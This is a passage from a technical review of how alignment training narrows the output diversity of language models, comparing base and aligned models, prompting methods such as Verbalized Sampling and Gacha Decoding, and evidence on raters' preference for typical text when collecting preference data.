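At 8B, the Tülu models have about twice the effective diversity of the base model. At 70B, the base model writes much better stories, and its effective diversity matches that of Tülu 3 after DPO and exceeds that of the final version. Meta's own aligned models score below their base models at both sizes. Averaged over three prompt styles and the Tülu models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, effective diversity is 9.1 for the base models, 16.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 16.9 after DPO. The raw scores support the claim that alignment can increase the variety of acceptable stories, but they show no further gain from preference training. They also suggest that the base model's disadvantage shrinks as models improve, though two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

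A second reason not to judge candidate pools by these scores is that averaging over pairs of stories can hide how quality varies within a pool. If every story from one model has a quality of 0.5, the product of the two qualities in any pair is 0.25. If half the stories from another model are perfect and half are worthless, the product is 1 for a quarter of pairs and 0 for the rest, which also averages 0.25. The measure treats the two models as equal, but a developer who can discard the worthless stories would much prefer the second.

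### How much of the loss was errors

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed attempt to separate the removal of errors from a real narrowing of output. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of three separate courses of training, called lineages.

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers followed.
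- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million further examples, from a wider range of sources and without the reasoning. It then has its own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. It comes in six versions, which differ mainly in the tasks that earn rewards.

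The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any written-out reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
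| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended up with nearly the same variety but lost it at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed little more. Instruct kept more at first, then lost much of it in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two teachers provide a narrow range of answers to imitate. This seems plausible, but Instruct began from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, so its extra training may also have contributed. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but produced much worse output, solving between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

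Think's reasoning might have made its answers alike. To check, the researchers gave Think an empty reasoning block so that it had to answer at once. They report that variety did not recover, while accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Their scores for summaries of Reddit posts are an exception, with variety rising from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of Think's summaries that a model judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the regained variety may have come from worse summaries.

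Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers, $D_a$, and again among only the correct ones, $D_c$. The part of the loss that remains after filtering is

$$\text{share from narrowing} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{aligned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{aligned}}}.$$

If variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.05 among correct answers, a quarter of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from wrong answers disappearing.

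| Task | What makes an answer correct | Reported share from narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | It obeys checkable instructions about format | 83.4% |
| Three sets of maths problems | The final answer is right | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP, short Python problems | The program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval, Python problems | The program passes its tests | under 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of broken programs, while most of the variety lost on IFEval consisted of answers that met the requirements, so both views of alignment are right about some tasks.

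The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the extremes. Dividing the reported scores for the final Think and Instruct models gives 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP, so the loss on MBPP could reflect mostly errors or mostly narrowing. The HumanEval comparison may depend on a small number of unusually easy problems, because $D_c$ can only be calculated where a model has at least two correct answers, and the base model had few. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

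Correct answers to the maths problems varied little, even from the base model. Its eight or nine correct answers to a typical GSM8K problem included an estimated 1.7 distinct answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the aligned models. The base model's correct code was more varied. A measure of structural difference between correct MBPP programs was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

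### From checkable tasks to creative ones

A maths problem has one right answer, so correct solutions can differ only in wording and method. Filtering for correctness therefore removes nearly all differences in content before variety is measured. This makes the maths and code percentages a poor guide to creative writing, where two good jokes about coffee can have only their topic in common.

IFEval comes closer, because an instruction to write a poem of a given length without commas leaves the content open, while a program can still check the length and the commas. But a dull or incoherent poem can also pass, so some of the 83.4% is likely to be variety that a reader would not miss.

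Karouzos and colleagues could not test stories for correctness, so they could measure only unfiltered variety. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, compared with 2.6 for sixteen from either final model. The final models' stories were more alike in content but used a much wider vocabulary, with a lexical score near 0.80 compared with 0.23 for the base model's. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the final models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

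That win rate shows that a typical base-model story is worse than an aligned one, but some base-model stories could still be good. If a base story beats an aligned one 3% of the time and the comparisons are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 16 base stories beats a given aligned story. The true chance is probably lower, since the wins are likely to cluster on certain prompts. For preference collection, the win rate is mainly a reason not to pair a raw base-model story with an aligned one, because the result is nearly always predictable and a reward model learns little from it.

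Output quality is even harder to judge on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and disputed topics, Think and Instruct each lost about 78% of the base model's variety. A checker can reject an incoherent reply, but it can't mark a religious or political position as an error the way it can a broken program. If the lost replies included coherent minority views, some of the lost variety was not poor output. These measurements can't settle whether that happened, because they record how far apart the answers are, not which positions disappeared.

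In a direct test, people would mark each sampled joke, story or opinion as acceptable or not, and researchers would count the different ones among those that passed. The story scores from Shypula and colleagues are a close substitute, but a language model did the marking, and the results varied with model size and alignment recipe.

### The cost of each distinct good answer

One model can be a better source of candidates than another even when both have the same quality-filtered diversity. Suppose a developer samples ten coffee jokes from a base model and ten from an aligned model. Seven of the base model's jokes are unusable, and the other three are good and all different. The aligned model's jokes are all acceptable, but they are versions of only three jokes. Each batch of ten contains three distinct good jokes, so both have an effective diversity of 0.3.

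Another ten samples would probably add more to the base model's batch than to the aligned model's. The base model hasn't repeated a good joke so far, which suggests that it can produce many more, while the aligned model has already repeated itself seven times.

To put numbers on this, imagine that there are 50 acceptable coffee jokes. The base model tells an acceptable one 30% of the time and is equally likely to tell any of the 50. The aligned model always tells an acceptable joke, but three favourites make up 50%, 30% and 17% of its output, and the other 47 share the remaining 3%. If joke $j$ has probability $p_j$ on each attempt, the expected number of distinct good jokes after $n$ samples is

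$$\sum_{j=1}^{50} \big(1 - (1-p_j)^n\big).$$

For the base model each $p_j$ is 0.006, so ten samples give 2.9 distinct good jokes on average, compared with 3.1 for the aligned model. With 100 samples, the base model gives 22.6 and the aligned model 5.9.

The developer must also find the good jokes among the bad ones. Suppose each sample costs 1 unit to generate, an automatic check costs 1 more, and a check by a person costs 10. In this example, all of the aligned model's jokes are acceptable, so they need no check. The example leaves out the cost of removing duplicates, which is low for both models.

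| Distinct good jokes wanted | Base samples needed | Aligned samples needed | Cost per joke, base with automatic check | Cost per joke, base with human check | Cost per joke, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7.3 | 40.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 34 | 7.0 | 38.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 29 | 177 | 7.3 | 39.9 | 22.1 |

The base model's cost per joke hardly changes over this range, while the aligned model's rises steeply once it has produced the jokes it generates most often. The base model becomes cheaper at four jokes, about as many as raters usually see at once, if the check is automatic, but the aligned model is still cheaper at eight if a person does the checking.

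The result depends heavily on 30% of the base model's jokes being acceptable. If only 3% were, getting four distinct good ones would take 139 samples and about 70 units per joke, even with an automatic check.

Discarding failures can close the gap with aligned models when a base model succeeds fairly often, but it can't do much when successes are very rare. On GSM8K, the base Olmo 3 solved 56% of problems at the first attempt, but at least one of 16 attempts was right on 94.8%, about the same as for the aligned models. On MBPP, the base model's success rate rose from 24% with one attempt to 54% with 16, while Instruct's rose from 38% to 53%. On HumanEval, the base model reached only 14% after 16 attempts, compared with Instruct's 98%.

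Assuming that every sample takes the same compute may be unfair to the base model, because shorter responses take less. On ConflictingQA, the chat model's answers were eleven times as long as the base model's. Model size matters too. Shypula and colleagues found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, produced the most distinct working programs for their size. A developer who can reliably check the outputs might therefore do better with many samples from a small model than a few from a large one.

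Tests are a reliable check on code. Checking a joke requires either a person, whose time costs about as much as a rater's, or a reward model, which may reject unusual jokes along with bad ones.

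## The view that aligned models keep the variety and can be prompted for it

Some evidence suggests that aligned models can supply varied answers themselves, which would leave a developer with far less checking to do. In the random-number experiment by West and Potts, aligned models that kept answering 7 to separate requests avoided repeating themselves when they gave ten numbers in one response. Alignment may therefore change a model's answers to ordinary requests more than it changes the range of answers the model can give. If so, a developer could get varied candidates by changing the prompt.

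### How Verbalized Sampling works

Verbalized Sampling is a prompt that asks an aligned model for several responses and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues provide a ready-made version for the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. It tells the model to sample five possible responses at random from the full distribution and to give each one its own tags and a numeric probability. The user's request, such as "Write a short story about a bear", stays the same.

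To collect $N$ responses with $k$ in each call, a developer makes $\lceil N/k \rceil$ calls, so 30 jokes at five per call take six calls. One call could produce all 30, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality drops when $k$ is too large. They used five per call for creative writing and 20 for questions with very short answers.

The model writes the probabilities as text; they are not computed from its next-token probabilities. Someone who needs a single response can use them to draw one of the five. The prompt can also set a threshold by telling the model to sample from the tails of the distribution instead of the full distribution, "such that the probability of each response is less than 0.10". On Gemini-2.5-Flash, lower thresholds gave more variety. The threshold can't be taken literally for stories, because any particular story of several hundred words has a true probability very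 close to zero. In practice, the threshold is a way to ask for answers other than the obvious ones.

In one variant, the model reasons step by step before it writes its five responses. In the other, the developer asks for five responses and then for five more in the same conversation, so the model has its earlier responses in its context when it writes the new ones.

### Why the form of the request might matter

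Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that alignment, partly because of typicality bias, pushes a model towards the single most probable output for any prompt. The form of that output depends on what the prompt asks for. Suppose a base model tells the police report joke 40% of the time, the "depresso" pun 30%, the latte joke 20% and the gap year joke 10%. A fully collapsed aligned model would then behave as follows.

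- **Asked for one joke**, it tells the police report joke every time.
- **Asked for a list of four**, it gives the most probable list, which might contain all four jokes. Someone who picks from the list at random gets each joke 25% of the time.
- **Asked for four jokes with probabilities**, it gives the four jokes with numbers attached. If the numbers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, drawing in proportion to them reproduces the base model's frequencies.

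In symbols, if the output contains responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ with stated probabilities $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_k$, then

$$P_{\text{list}}(y_i) = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{distribution}}(y_i) = \hat{p}_i.$$

The second expression equals the base model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ if the stated probabilities are accurate and the output includes everything the base model might write. If each stated probability is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, each resulting frequency is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

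Much of this is assumed. The proof shows that a prompt for a distribution can reproduce the base model's frequencies if the model states the right probability for every possible response, but it gives no reason to expect that an aligned model will. Zhang and colleagues also assume total collapse, and they themselves call that assumption coarse. Taken literally, it would mean that six calls all return the same five jokes.

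One experiment does test the stated probabilities. The researchers asked Claude-4-Sonnet for US states with probabilities, averaged the numbers over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was 0.12, where 0 would be a perfect match. Direct prompting mostly produced California and Texas. But a model could produce sensible numbers from general knowledge of which states are prominent, without access to the probabilities it had before alignment, and it has no similar knowledge about coffee jokes.

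The stated probabilities matter less for candidate pools than for other uses. A developer who shows raters all four jokes doesn't sample from the list, so it makes no difference whether the police report joke has a probability of 25% or 40%. Verbalized Sampling can then improve on a plain list only if asking for probabilities leads the model to write different jokes.

Even when someone has to draw a single response, the model's stated probabilities may not help much. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding whether to donate to a charity, and compared the donations with those of real participants, using a statistic that is 0 for a perfect match. The statistic averaged 0.390 with direct prompting, 0.246 when the researchers drew each reply by its stated probability, and 0.198 when they drew replies at random. However, the model also chose how many replies to write in the random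 version, which may have affected the result.

### Results on poems, stories and jokes

In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with direct prompting. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, measured diversity by embedding similarity, and had Claude-3.7-Sonnet score quality. The table shows averages of their per-model results, over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes. All scores are out of 100.

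| Way of asking | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality | Jokes: diversity | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one per call | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| One after another in a conversation | 14.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 84.2 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 83.9 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
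| Verbalized Sampling with reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement in variety comes from asking for several responses at once. Asking for a plain list produces 85% of the standard version's gain on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories, and asking for probabilities adds the rest. On stories, both prompts lower quality by about three points. The multi-turn version recovers most of that loss, and on poems it scores better than direct prompting on both variety and quality.

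Models varied widely around these averages. The standard version lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-70B's jokes from 84.3 to 76.4 and of its poems from 48.7 to 41.5, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost no quality on either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more, and report that GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller counterparts. There are exceptions, such as poems, where the standard version raised GPT-4.1-mini's diversity by 6.4 points and GPT-4.1's by only 4.6.

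People also noticed the difference. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators rated 90 pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Both responses in a pair came from the same model and prompting method.

| Task and model | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
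| Jokes, Qwen3-235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list was nearly as good as Verbalized Sampling for jokes but hardly helped with stories. Each average comes from only 30 pairs and each row from a single model, so the small gaps are not very reliable. Annotators also agreed less about poems than about stories or jokes. They rated only how different the responses were, not which they preferred or whether either was any good, so the ratings are not preference data.

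### How much of the base model's variety returns

Zhang and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with a base model by running the poem task on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and its Llama-3.1 base model. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% through every training stage.

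The paper's headline figures are ratios of these scores. After DPO, direct prompting retains 23.8% of the base model's diversity (10.8/45.4), while Verbalized Sampling retains 66.8%, a score of about 30.3%. On these numbers, Verbalized Sampling recovers all the diversity that direct prompting lost in DPO, but only a little over a third of what it lost in supervised fine-tuning.

The score doesn't measure what the poems are about, so 66.8% isn't the share of the base model's poems that prompting recovers. A base model that writes about debt, trains and war could get the same score as an aligned model that writes about the sea, autumn and the stars. The base model's 45.4% also covers all its output, good and bad, so some of the unrecovered third may come from poems not worth recovering.

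A test with a known set of valid answers can show whether prompting can recover specific responses. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers to each question. Direct prompting produced 10% of the valid answers on average, asking for a plain list 64%, Verbalized Sampling 67%, and its multi-turn version 71%. At least 96% of the answers were correct with every method. The last three methods therefore recovered specific answers that had almost vanished from ordinary sampling, but the web is full of complete lists of US states, and there are no such lists of jokes or opinions to copy.

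The sample outputs suggest that the variety recovered by prompting is often fairly conventional. Asked five times for a joke about cars, one model gave the same joke about a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling it gave five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a Toy-Yoda and one about a sheep with a Lamb-orghini, but all five were puns, so a rater who prefers dry humour still has nothing to choose. When the topic was fairy tales, the fifth joke from Verbalized Sampling was one about Cinderella that direct prompting had already produced twice. Stories changed more than jokes did. Those from direct prompting kept opening with a woman called Elara who had vanished from her bed, while Verbalized Sampling produced a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses mid-set.

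Zhu and colleagues, working before Verbalized Sampling appeared, were less optimistic about prompting. They tried several methods on GPT-4o and compared its output with that of the base Llama-3.1-70B. Lower similarity again means more variety.

| Source of the maths problems | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a new set of examples in each prompt | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, separate requests | 0.427 |
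| GPT-4o, each problem to differ from the earlier ones | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, several problems in one response | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o, a different persona for each problem | 0.308 |
| Base Llama-3.1-70B | 0.313 |

Only personas matched the base model, and most of the variety they added was superficial. Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close the gap, but their figures for lists are more encouraging. Asking for several items in one response closed 70% of the gap on maths problems. On emails it closed 94%, lowering similarity from 0.574 to 0.363, against 0.350 for the base model. GPT-4o is not an aligned version of Llama-3.1-70B, so some of the difference between them has nothing to do with alignment. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o because Llama's aligned models often went off track on these prompts.

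### Choosing with outside random numbers

All these prompts still rely on the model to vary its own choices. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require this. The method, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, builds a story as follows.

1. The model names four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting or the narrator, without making them.
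2. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and an ordinary random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit what the generator has already picked, and the generator picks again. This repeats until all four decisions are settled.
4. The model suggests eight overall approaches that fit those decisions, and the generator picks one of them.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model writes the story from the finished plan.

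This gives $32^4 \times 8$, or about 8.4 million, possible plans. Each choice affects the later options, so a story set in ancient Rome can lead to gladiators or senate plots, which might never appear in a general list of story ideas.

The random number generator is essential. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 pick from its own options, diversity on open-ended chat requests fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because its picks clustered around the middle of each list. This is good evidence that aligned models keep much of their variety, since the model could list plenty of usable options but failed when it had to choose among them.

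To compare methods, Geng and colleagues used the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of completely different responses that would give the same variety. They counted only responses whose quality exceeded 95% of the direct-prompting average for the same prompt. One method, "random string", puts arbitrary characters in the prompt and tells the model to base its choices on them. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 responses per prompt.

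| Method | Chat: diversity | Chat: share passing | Stories: diversity | Stories: share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Random string | 2.89 | 97.7% | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 95.4% | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Personas | 5.54 | 93.8% | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |

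Plain lists beat Verbalized Sampling on chat requests for all four main models tested, which contradicts the earlier results. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected far more responses per prompt. They chose 32 items per list for chat and eight for stories.

On stories, Verbalized Sampling instead did better than lists, again for all four models. Only 3.5% to 32.4% of listed stories passed the quality test, depending on the model. But the prompt for Verbalized Sampling asked for about 400 words per story, while the list prompt gave no length. Without the length instruction, Verbalized Sampling had returned single sentences. Some of its lead may therefore come from the word count and not from the probabilities.

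Gacha Decoding's lead also needs qualifying. For stories, the researchers told every method which eight attributes counted towards diversity, and a method that randomises one decision at a time can probably make full use of that information. A language model judged quality, and for chat requests it judged only whether each response was a valid answer. Gacha Decoding also needs many more model calls than listing does. Geng and colleagues report that about 55 of its chat responses covered as much variety as 256 from lists. With a planning step for each response, those 55 take about 385 short calls, while the 256 listed responses take eight long ones.

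The comparison also included no base model, so it is unclear whether Gacha Decoding restores lost variety or creates variety of another kind. It picks evenly from the options the model lists, so a rare option on the list becomes as likely as a common one. Asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment block, Opus 4.8 with Gacha Decoding wrote several in the second person, which no other method did in 256 attempts. A base model might seldom write one either. Such a mismatch in frequency would be a problem for someone simulating a population, but in a candidate pool, good alternatives matter more than realistic frequencies.

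### Candidates that depend on each other

Candidates from one call depend on each other, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Negatively correlated sampling deliberately uses this dependence. The dependence also means that 30 jokes from six calls are not 30 independent attempts. The model can avoid repeating a joke only if it told that joke in the same call.

Geng and colleagues made models always take the most probable token to measure how much the diversity of lists depends on chance differences between calls. On chat requests, the diversity of GPT-OSS-120B's lists fell by 38%, compared with 5% for Gacha Decoding. A developer can reduce repetition between calls by requesting more candidates in each one, but longer lists eventually reduce quality. A developer can also continue the same conversation, which lowered quality less than a single list did in the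 creative-writing results.

Asking for different answers can also produce worse ones when a question has only one good answer. A model asked for five different replies about swallowing watermelon seeds has to either paraphrase the right answer or give wrong ones. On 300 factual questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the top answer from Verbalized Sampling was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting, so the top answer was no less accurate. But that figure doesn't cover the other four answers, which would also go to raters.

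Candidates from one call may also differ in ways that have little to do with their ideas. If the fourth story in a list is half as long as the first, a rater may pick the first because it looks finished. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour length. Setting a target length in the prompt would reduce this problem. Drawing a pool's candidates from the same position in several calls would also reduce it, but the candidates would repeat each other more.

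### Collecting candidates without a base model

Someone who collects preference data through a commercial service may have no option but prompting. Verbalized Sampling, lists, personas and Gacha Decoding all work without the model's weights or token probabilities, so they can be used with the most capable closed models.

Most comparisons are also small enough that one call can produce all the responses a rater sees. The aligned model in the earlier example needed about 177 separate attempts to tell eight different jokes, but a single request for eight might produce them all. Zhang and colleagues count the extra computation as a limitation, because generating five responses takes more computation than generating one. This matters less for preference collection, which needs several responses anyway.

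For short responses such as jokes or slogans, asking the model for a plain list is a sensible first choice, since this is the simplest prompt and it gets most of the available variety. Variety is harder to get in long responses. Separate calls with different personas kept quality high in the story tests, although a collector should check that the personas change more than the setting. Gacha Decoding had the best results, but its advantage over other methods grew with the number of responses, and the experiments used hundreds per prompt, so it is less clear how much it would add to a pool of four.

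All of this evidence comes from diversity scores, model judges and similarity ratings. None of these studies asked people to choose between the candidates. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a practical test by training models on synthetic maths problems. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash write 1,000 problems with each prompting method, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The more varied problems made better training data. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% with lists, 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling and 37.5% with its multi-turn version.

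Planned choices may be most useful when a collector already knows which kind of answer is missing. For the user struggling with a loss, the collector could make "religious or secular" one of the choices and pick between the two at random. About half the replies would then draw on faith, even if the model rarely writes such replies by default. But someone has to think of that choice first, or the model has to list it. A base model's samples can include kinds of answer that neither a person nor the model would have listed.

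## Whether raters reward unusual responses

A varied candidate pool improves preference data only if raters sometimes choose the unusual responses in it. If they nearly always pick familiar ones, training on their choices will push the model towards conventional answers, however varied the pool was.

### A poetry contest between base and aligned models

The most direct evidence comes from West and Potts, who had people compare poems by base and aligned models. The models were the 70B versions of base Llama 3.1, Llama-Instruct and Tülu-Full. Each model wrote poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones until it had 20 four-line poems on each topic, and West and Potts then drew five of each 20 at random. Requiring four lines probably removed some of the base model's worst failures before any rater saw them.

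Crowd workers compared random pairs from the 15 poems on a topic. In separate tasks, they chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem, or the one they preferred. They made 60 comparisons for each question and topic, 720 in all. West and Potts turned these into rankings with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how many of the four topics each model won.

| Model | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Most preferred poem |
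|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The most original poem about coffee described adenosine dancing through the poet's receptors, but raters preferred a Tülu poem about a bean from distant lands. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with "Softly", and two of them won the contests for pleasantness and preference. A rater who sees two poems at a time has little reason to penalise a model for writing the same poem repeatedly.

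West and Potts also compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. With only four rankings of 15 poems, chance could easily produce an average of −0.08, so the result suggests that raters were indifferent to originality, not that they disliked it. The rankings are also noisy, because each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per question, and noise tends to bring correlations closer to zero.

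The base model's four wins for originality are fairly convincing. If all three models were equally likely to write the winning poem, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four contests. Its single win for preference is much weaker evidence that raters liked its poems less, since it would average 1.3 wins by chance. Its poems' median preference rank is better evidence, at 10.5 out of 15, the lowest of the three models.

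West and Potts suggest that the base model had both a low median and a first place because raters disagreed strongly about its poems. A model that writes a few very good poems and many weak ones could also get this result. Either way, these pairs were less predictable than the story comparisons by Karouzos and colleagues, where a model judge preferred the aligned models about 97% of the time. If the base model's average rank was close to its median, its poems ranked above an aligned model's in about a quarter of pairs, which is often enough for a reward model to learn something from the result. But these were very short poems from a larger model, and the figure comes from final rankings, not individual votes.

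### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues base their case for typicality bias on psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model splits the gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, into a difference in quality and a difference in typicality:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[r_{\text{true}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{true}}(x,y_2)\big] + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

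Here $r_{\text{true}}$ measures how well a response performs its task, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the base model assigns to it. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally good responses. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce this bias.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The response that was more probable under a base model had the higher helpfulness rating more often than not. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means that a response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about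 59% of the time.

Putting this reward into the solution of the training objective given earlier produces

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common. Suppose a base model produces two equally good jokes, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. The odds of the first joke over the second rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{6.7}$, or about 15, so the split becomes 94% to 6%.

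However, this calculation applies $\alpha$ to the log-probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token. The whole-response log-probability is that average multiplied by the number of tokens, so for two responses of $T$ tokens each, the measured bias gives an exponent of $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. The 94% figure would hold for one-token answers, but if each joke has 20 tokens, the exponent is about 1.29 and the split moves only from 60/40 to 63/37.

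The larger exponent is also hard to reconcile with the studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which found that raters tend to favour longer answers. Each extra token typically lowers a response's log-probability by one unit, so with this exponent 100 extra tokens would lower its reward by 57 points, and raters would almost never choose the longer answer.

The bias can matter even on the per-token scale. If one response's average log-probability per token is higher by $\Delta$, the bias multiplies its frequency relative to the other by $e^{\alpha\Delta/\beta}$. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report realistic values for $\Delta$. They had OLMo-2-7B and Zephyr write very short stories at each stage of training, then used a base model from the other family to measure how predictable the stories were. The aligned models' stories had a higher average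 log-probability per token than the base models' stories, by 0.13 to 0.18 for OLMo-2 and by 0.51 to 0.52 for Zephyr.

With $\alpha = 0.57$, gaps of that size would lead a rater to choose the aligned story over an equally good base story 52% to 57% of the time. Typicality bias therefore explains very little of the base models' heavy losses in story comparisons, most of which are probably due to quality. Training could still turn this slight preference into a large difference in output. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, it would multiply the more typical story's frequency relative to the other by between 2 and 20. These figures are only a rough guide because they apply an estimate from HelpSteer to fiction.

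### Doubts about the size of the bias

The HelpSteer test matched responses for correctness but not for clarity, tone or length. Clear sentences are often both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the measured preference for typical text may be a preference for clarity. Length could also skew the result, because the first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so a longer response can have a higher average probability per token. In an extreme case, Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without their prompts and found the one-word completion "Silence" highly unpredictable. The regression by Zhang and colleagues includes no term for length, so raters who like long answers could appear to like typical ones.

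Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, and the preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. But they couldn't match these pairs for correctness, so better responses may simply have been easier to predict. Two of the datasets used only human judgments, one used labels from GPT-4, and one used a mixture of sources.

If preference training passes on a strong typicality bias, models should write more predictably after DPO than before it. Nik Khah and Bahreini found almost no sign of this. OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and 7.0% less after DPO. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%. The whole drop therefore came from imitating example answers, before any training on preference comparisons. Even that stage doesn't always make a model's writing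 less varied, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset.

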